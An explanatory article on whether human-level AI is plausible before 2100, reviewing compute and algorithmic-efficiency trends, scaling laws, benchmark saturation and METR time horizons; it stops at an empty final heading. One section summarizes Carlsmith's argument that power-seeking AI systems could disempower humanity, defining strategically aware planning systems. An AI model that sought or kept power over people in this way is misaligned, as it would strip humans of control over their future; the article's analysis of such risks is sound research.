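# Does rapid AI progress make human-level or more capable AI plausible before 2100?

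## What does the claim say, and how does the argument for it run?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, from writing software to planning an experiment or negotiating a contract. The idea is as old as the field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that over the last decade, human-level AI went from far-fetched speculation to a target that many of the largest AI organizations hope to reach within ten years.

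Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that people could build human-level or more capable AI within decades. The evidence for this assumption is separate from the questions of whether such systems would seek power and whether anyone could make them safe. The assumption has a strong version (arrival within a few years) and a weaker one (arrival at some point before 2100).

### Training, compute and exponential growth

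Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, shifts each number slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Developers then usually fine-tune the network by training it on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general.

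Much of the cost of training an AI model comes from arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers that a chip stores as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) places these operations among the most basic steps that a processor performs. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists FLOP as a common measure of compute. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Better methods can reach the same performance with less compute, which is called higher algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen reference year.

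Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing faults in real software. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum possible score that it no longer separates them.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it multiplies by *g* every year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *g*. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, doubling about every six months. At that rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. A modest error in the rate leads to a very large error in the forecast. At threefold a year, compute would grow by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, roughly one-eighteenth as much.

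### Possible, affordable, built

"Human-level AI before 2100" can refer to claims of different strength. The weakest is that no law of nature forbids human-level AI. The usual evidence is the human brain, a physical object that already performs at that level. A stronger claim is that human-level AI will become feasible at a price some company or government could afford. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined a task as feasible for AI if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. The strongest claim is that human-level AI will actually exist by 2100. This depends on politics as well as engineering, because somebody must decide to build the system, and no war, ban or economic collapse can delay it past 2100.

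Existence in a laboratory is also some distance from visible effects on the world. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction and checking, separate three stages:

- **Capability:** one system has the ability, probably inside the company that developed it.
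- **Deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the ability.
- **Social transformation:** effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electric power. Software may spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct, because their forecasts concern different stages. Capability is the stage that matters most for risk, since a dangerous ability can have consequences before many people use the system that has it.

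### Five names for the target

Forecasters' terms for advanced AI differ in how much the AI must be able to do and in which stage they describe.

| Term | Condition | What a date for it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across most or all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Affordable feasibility |
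| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Affordable feasibility |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Social transformation or, for some authors, the capability to cause it |
| AI able to disempower humanity | AI has the planning, strategic understanding and skills to take power from people, if someone used it that way or it were so disposed | Capability |

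AGI is the loosest of these terms. Sarma and colleagues use it mainly for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also record stricter definitions, such as parity with the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a psychometric definition that gives a percentage score. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent on that scale and its successor GPT-5 at 57 percent. A date for "AGI" is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a definition.

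Two definitions of HLMI are in circulation. Grace and colleagues told their survey respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues list an older definition from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That bar is a good deal lower, because machines need only match a typical human in most professions, rather than beat the whole workforce on quality and price at every task. HLMI dates from the surveys by Grace and colleagues use the first definition.

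The same survey put the 50 percent date for FAOL at 2116, against 2047 for HLMI, even though FAOL looks like the same event with occupations in place of tasks. The forecasting review *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggests that some respondents may have taken "automation" to mean adoption, which may explain part of the gap. The HLMI question was also conditional on human scientific activity continuing without major negative disruption, a condition the FAOL question lacked. The HLMI date is therefore a forecast for a world without such disruption, and the probability for the actual world is lower.

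The date of transformative AI depends on whether the term refers to the change itself or to AI capable of bringing it about. A date for the change must allow for the time that adoption takes. *Timelines to Transformative AI* uses the second meaning, so a system could qualify while still in the laboratory.

A person with a consistent view of the future can therefore give dates decades apart. Suppose an observer expects AI to surpass the best human strategists, hackers and scientists by 2035, and thinks these skills would be enough to take power. She expects AI to match people at all desk work by 2045, to wire houses and perform surgery more cheaply than people by 2065, and to have transformed the economy by 2080. These dates are invented, but each is a fair answer to when "advanced AI" will arrive.

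### How probable is "plausible"?

In its weakest sense, "plausible" means that nobody can rule the event out. Human-level AI before 2100 easily meets that standard, but so do many events that never happen. In everyday argument, the word often means more likely than not.

The sense of "plausible" that matters most for policy falls between these and means likely enough to plan for. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, for which governments need comprehensive plans even if they consider the event improbable. The probability that justifies planning is not fixed, but falls as the possible harm grows and rises with the cost of preparing. Arguments about AI risk generally rely on this sense, so showing that AGI by 2100 is less likely than not would leave the case for preparation mostly intact.

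### Carlsmith's premise

A well-known argument about AI risk shows how the assumption about timing enters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, reasons in six premises toward the conclusion that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His first premise is that by then it will become possible and financially feasible to build systems with three properties:

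- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** they pursue objectives by drawing up plans and carrying them out, and they rely on some model of the world to do so.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

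He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in his sense but lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that only writes out a business plan on request does not qualify either, because it does not choose its outputs to carry out the plan.

Carlsmith deliberately sets this bar below AGI. An APS system could be very bad at most human jobs and still count if it excelled at a few that bring power. He concedes that the definition includes some systems that would not be very threatening, and describes his conditions as closer to necessary for danger than sufficient. APS is therefore the closest concept in his argument to AI that could disempower humanity, though the two are not quite the same.

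Carlsmith assigns the premise a probability of 65 percent. He writes that he bases this mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not set out, and on studies by Open Philanthropy. He also cites other forecasts. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which compares the compute needed for machine learning with that of the human brain, put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65 percent. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, implied a probability of more than 30 or more than 50 percent for HLMI by 2066, depending on how the surveyors framed the question. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65 percent, but he found a figure under 10 percent "weirdly confident".

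Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate is little more than a considered judgment. Its two main supports come from one organization, and he warns that the people he talks to most are heavily selected for worry about AI. In May 2022 he raised his estimate of the overall risk from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but he published no new figure for this premise. The premise also covers only whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070. He separately gives an 80 percent chance that, if they are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them, so the probability of both is 52 percent. Still, anyone who accepts 65 percent for 2070 must accept at least 65 percent for 2100.

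### The argument from progress

Carlsmith leaves the trajectory of AI largely to other studies. The reasoning that connects recent progress to human-level AI runs roughly as follows.

1. The inputs to AI (compute, money and better algorithms) have grown very fast, and scores on benchmarks have risen with them.
2. The scores track real ability: systems that do better on the tests also do better at the work for which the tests stand in.
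3. Enough further growth in the inputs is available before 2100 to raise that ability to the human level.
4. No barrier lies below the human level, so that nothing in human thought is permanently out of reach of such methods or their successors.
5. Human-level AI will therefore become feasible before 2100.

The rise in inputs and scores can be measured, but every later step in the argument is open to serious dispute. For example, whether further growth is enough depends on how much compute each added unit of ability requires, which Genewein and colleagues regard as unsettled. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in ability. If each further gain takes exponentially more effective compute, the same growth produces only slow, linear progress.

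Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes a "no human ceiling" assumption, under which AI continues to improve after it equals the most capable people. Step 4 is a weaker claim about barriers, since it covers only progress up to that point. Step 5 is not a prediction that human-level AI will exist, because somebody must also want to build it and be free to do so.

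The same basic argument can support a claim about the next few years only with added premises, the most important of which concerns pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If human-level AI required a million times more effective compute than today's best systems used, a figure chosen purely for illustration, growth at that rate would get there in six years. Getting there over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would require growth of only 21 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.7 years instead of every 3.6 months. Even if investment stalled for a decade, effective compute could still grow a millionfold by 2100.

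A short-term forecast also depends on present methods, or close variants, being good enough, because a few years leave little time to discover, develop and scale up a replacement. Over seven decades, a new approach could replace one that had stopped yielding progress. Benchmarks also matter less to the longer claim. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 must measure fairly precisely how far today's systems are from human ability, and inflated scores would make the forecast unreliable. For 2100, it is enough that real ability is rising and continues to rise. Many short-term forecasts also assume that AI will speed up AI research, which the longer claim doesn't require.

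A permanent barrier below the human level would defeat both claims. A long disruption, such as a major war or a lasting international ban, mainly threatens the claim for 2100, if that claim is about whether such AI will exist by then, because seven decades give far more time for one to occur than five years do. If 2030 or 2035 passes without AGI, that will count heavily against the forecasters who named those years, but only slightly against arrival by 2100, unless the delay also reveals a barrier that more time and new methods could not remove.

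## How fast are computing power and algorithms improving?

Effective compute has grown because chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar, companies spend more, training runs last longer, and better methods get more performance out of each operation. Researchers can track chips and spending reasonably well, but their estimates of the gain from better methods range from none to sixtyfold a year.

### Chips, money and time

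*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. The fourfold rate from Genewein and colleagues covers the largest machine-learning runs over a decade.

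The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A processor performing a million billion operations a second would need roughly 16,000 years to do the same work. Newer models may have used more, but developers often don't disclose the figure.

The dashboard gives no rate for algorithmic efficiency. The closest thing to one is a personal estimate by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, in the organization's February 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

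| Quantity | Epoch AI's rate per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x (4x to 6x) |
| Cost of training | 3.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x (1.36x to 1.66x) |
| Length of training | Named as a source of growth, without a rate |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 10x (2x to 50x), Anson Ho's guess |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2x, close to the measured growth in training compute, although the two rates cover slightly different years. The growth in cost already includes the effect of longer training, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

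The chip figure comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which divides the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The calculation uses the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which chips seldom reach in practice, and three years is a short period to project from. However, Genewein and colleagues estimate a similar rate over six decades, with compute per dollar growing about 1.5x a year.

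Spending has therefore contributed far more than better chips, and it is the factor most obviously subject to limits. According to the dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If training runs kept growing 5x a year, a single run's share of new computing power would double every year, which cannot go on for long.

### What more compute buys

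In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error of a language model falls along a smooth curve as its size, its training data and its compute grow. Such a curve is a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised version in 2022, often known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the other five quantities to the results of many training runs. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited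 data. Training compute is approximately 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token.

Suppose for simplicity that α and β are both 0.3. A developer with a hundred times more compute can train a model ten times larger on ten times more data. Each of the last two terms then shrinks by a factor of 10 to the power 0.3, or about 2. Each halving of the error that training can remove therefore takes a hundredfold increase in compute, or nearly three years of growth at 5x a year.

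Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan favored larger models with relatively little extra data, while Hoffmann favored increasing both in equal proportion. Later researchers traced Kaplan's result partly to the small scale of his experiments and the way he counted parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that, at the scale of the largest models of the time, a developer who switched from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's would need a half to a quarter as much compute to reach the same error.

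A scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, but not when, or with how much compute, a model will be able to find a software vulnerability or design an experiment. A small, steady fall in error can produce a sudden jump in a particular skill. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 82 percent.

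Researchers disagree about how often real abilities appear suddenly. Some have reported many "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, while others attribute most of these to how the tests are scored. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older essay, favors the view that abilities improve predictably. It cites work by David Owen, who found that average scores over broad collections of tasks rise smoothly with scale, and it argues that economically valuable work resembles such a collection more than any single task. That is a reasonable argument about the overall pace of automation, but it is less reassuring about danger, which may depend on a few particular skills.

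### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. If a model from 2024 matches one from 2022 with a ninth of the compute, efficiency has risen threefold a year. Few pairs of models match so neatly, so researchers use one of two methods. One is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fit a line through them. The other is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and time across a large set of models.

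Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took the second approach. They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Hoffmann formula in which each year of progress in effect multiplies a model's parameters and data by constant factors. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the source of the widely quoted figure of about 3x a year.

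At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, mostly because of physical compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

A collection of text measures only prediction, and most tests of more useful skills saturate too quickly to support a long comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that the score C depends on training compute F as

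C = k ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked within three families of models from the company Meta, each of which used a single training recipe at several sizes, so that compute was the main difference between members of a family. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model and see how fast it rose at the frontier, which was 0.297 a year. A yearly rise of 0.297 in b is worth as much as multiplying compute by e to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

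That 6x is a weak estimate, because k was estimated from twelve models. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. LLaMA 3.1, the family with the lowest k, implies a gain of about 20x a year, while LLaMA 2 implies about 4x. Across the three families, the plausible range is from 1x, or no gain, to 50x.

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper takes the first approach, drawing lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached or exceeded a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

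| Estimate | Models | Measure of performance | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | About 3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | To 2025 | Score from 38 benchmarks | About 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Capability score from the firm Artificial Analysis | 16x to 60x |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, the later phase that makes the model more useful, and covers years in which developers greatly improved post-training.

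MIRI's estimate also measures something different, which is how quickly followers can reproduce a leader's results with little compute. A follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of a language model called BERT using 3 percent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and the usual accounting leaves that compute out. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but this doesn't show that the same amount of compute could produce new ones. The 60x figure is relevant to how fast dangerous abilities might spread, but it is a poor guide to how fast the most advanced systems improve.

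Sparse data makes estimates of algorithmic progress very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold monthly gain in efficiency would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

The statistical studies have a different weakness. Their formulas assume that the quality of methods depends only on the date, although some companies have much better methods than others. If the companies with the most compute also had the best methods, the formulas cannot separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have made the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues much too high or much too low. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

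Prices provide an outside check. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by 5x to 10x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that they attribute about 3x of this to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and looking only at openly available models to limit the effect of competition. This matches the older 3x figure, but the support is weaker than it looks because these prices reflect the cost of running models, not training them.

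Anson Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency has risen 10x a year, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x, which is a fair summary of the evidence. Efficiency has very probably risen several-fold a year, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

### Better data and larger runs

If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. That would be strange, because the two models have broadly similar designs.

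Better data may explain much of the difference. Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages, while later ones select and rewrite their data and generate some of it with other models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cannot separate better data from better algorithms, because both reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge points out that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenues of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he can tell, from large AI laboratories. He also notes that an older model such as Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than a newer one. That knowledge has little use, but the example shows that some of the measured gain comes from focusing training on the skills that people test.

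The other explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half of the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far short of the factor of 22,000 in the earlier estimate.

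The results changed when the researchers trained models at several sizes. At a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and at a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to the size of typical notable models in 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the improvements whose value did not depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

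On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just two, whose benefits grew as developers built larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same further improvement that halves the compute required at any size. Their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays constant when measured against ordinary transformers.

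The experiments are small for such a large conclusion. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending a curve across about five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope would change the result a lot. The authors concede that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs look better. Anson Ho points out that abilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than returns to scale would.

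If the finding holds even in part, progress in algorithms depends partly on growth in compute. If training runs grew more slowly, efficiency would also improve more slowly, and some improvements might go unnoticed because nobody had tried them at the scale where they help. Forecasts that assume algorithms will keep improving at the same rate when compute stops growing would be too optimistic.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

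Since 2024, developers have relied more on two ways to improve performance that pre-training scaling laws do not cover. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a calculation or a piece of code that must pass a test, and the model makes many attempts. The program scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful kinds more likely. Human-written examples no longer limit the model's performance, because it can find solutions that appear nowhere in its training text.

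The other route is to let the model compute for longer when someone uses it. A "reasoning" model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning makes the extra computation more useful by rewarding the steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent examples, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

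Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models matched conventional models trained with about ten times the compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain, at least on some benchmarks, to the gain from the transformer. The drawback is that a developer pays for training once, whereas every long answer costs more than a short one. But that cost is falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks of many steps, grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

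These methods make training compute a less complete measure of progress than it was in 2020. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Too little information about post-training is public to estimate a reliable trend. These methods also still need scale. Anson Ho thinks the same training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

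### Multiplying the factors

If compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6x instead, effective compute grows 30x a year, or about 24 million-fold in five years. Genewein and colleagues reach their lower figure of 10x by multiplying 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for total investment in hardware and 3x for algorithms, and rounding down. The table below keeps compute growth at 5x a year and varies the growth in algorithmic efficiency across the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

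| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Growth in five years | Years to grow 24 million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (no gain) | 5x | 3,125-fold | 10.6 |
| 3x | 15x | 760,000-fold | 6.3 |
| 6x | 30x | 24 million-fold | 5.0 |
| 50x | 250x | About 1 trillion-fold | 3.1 |

Performance is much less uncertain than the growth figures in the third column. Under the simplified scaling law above, 760,000-fold growth cuts the removable error to about an eighth of its starting value, and 24-million-fold growth cuts it to about a thirteenth.

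The last column is more useful for a claim about 2100. If algorithms improved 3x a year instead of 6x, effective compute would reach a given level little more than a year later. With no algorithmic improvement at all, the delay would still be less than six years. The delays stay this short only if physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which depends on money, chips, power and data.

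## How fast are AI systems improving on tests, and where do the trends lead?

Most evidence that growth in effective compute makes AI systems more capable comes from tests. Trends in test results are harder to establish than trends in compute, because most tests are useful for only a few years.

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has observed this in its own tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how models did on three sets of problems. SWAA contains single steps of software work that take a person up to 30 seconds. HCAST contains software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. The table gives average success rates.

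| Model | Released | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (a later equivalent) | 2020 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Not reported | 65% | 40% |

Models had saturated SWAA by 2023, before any had made progress on RE-Bench. They soon came close to saturating RE-Bench too. METR later reduced it to five tasks, and on four of them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of attempts. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of attempts on the same four tasks.

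Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Part of the reason is how they are built. For example, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, excludes questions that the best models of the time could answer. Scores on such a test start near zero whatever the models' general ability, so neither the low start nor the steep rise that follows shows how far AI is from human performance. Errors in the questions and leaks of the answers into training data also distort scores.

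### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by connecting old tests to new ones. It uses the same method as the capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method comes from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques that psychologists developed to compare people who answered different exam questions.

In its standard form, the theory gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The probability of a correct answer is

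p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. It rises toward 1 as ability exceeds difficulty, and a larger *s* makes the rise steeper. The ECI treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an old benchmark and 20 percent on a new one, and both slopes are 1. The new benchmark is then about 3.6 units harder. If model B scores 50 percent on the new benchmark, its ability is about 1.4 units above A's, and the formula predicts that it would score 97 percent on the old one. A chain of such overlaps can allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

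However, the ECI's units have no meaning outside the index. The model would fit the data equally well if you added a constant to every ability and difficulty or stretched the whole scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as the tradeoff for combining so many benchmarks. The ECI can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but no point on it corresponds to human-level ability, so extending its trend line doesn't give a date for AGI.

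### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human, a scale that people can interpret. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. For the original study, it paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR had no usable times, its researchers estimated the length.

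Each model then attempts each task about eight times, with tools that let it write and run code. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the same S shape as the curve in item response theory:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80 percent horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

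A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 has an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes and a predicted success rate of 20 percent on a five-hour task. This fivefold gap between the horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Both horizons had doubled at almost the same rate.

Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

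### From two seconds to half a day

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task collection from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table combines those estimates with the original estimate for GPT-2 and later estimates for the two newest models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Very wide |
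| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

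The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025 (95 percent interval 166 to 240 days). Time Horizon 1.1 gives a similar 196 days for the whole period. For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time is 131 days (interval 107 to 161), and for those released since 2024 it is 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the rate in METR's original plot as four months, but the 2025 study found seven, and four months matches the trend since 2023.

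Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The fit since 2024 also uses few models and covers the period when developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily. Kwa and colleagues think this training is more likely than not to keep growth above the older trend, but say it may have given a one-time boost.

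Even so, the seven-month trend has held up well as a cautious forecast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, it implied a little over three hours a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was five.

### The limits of the measurement

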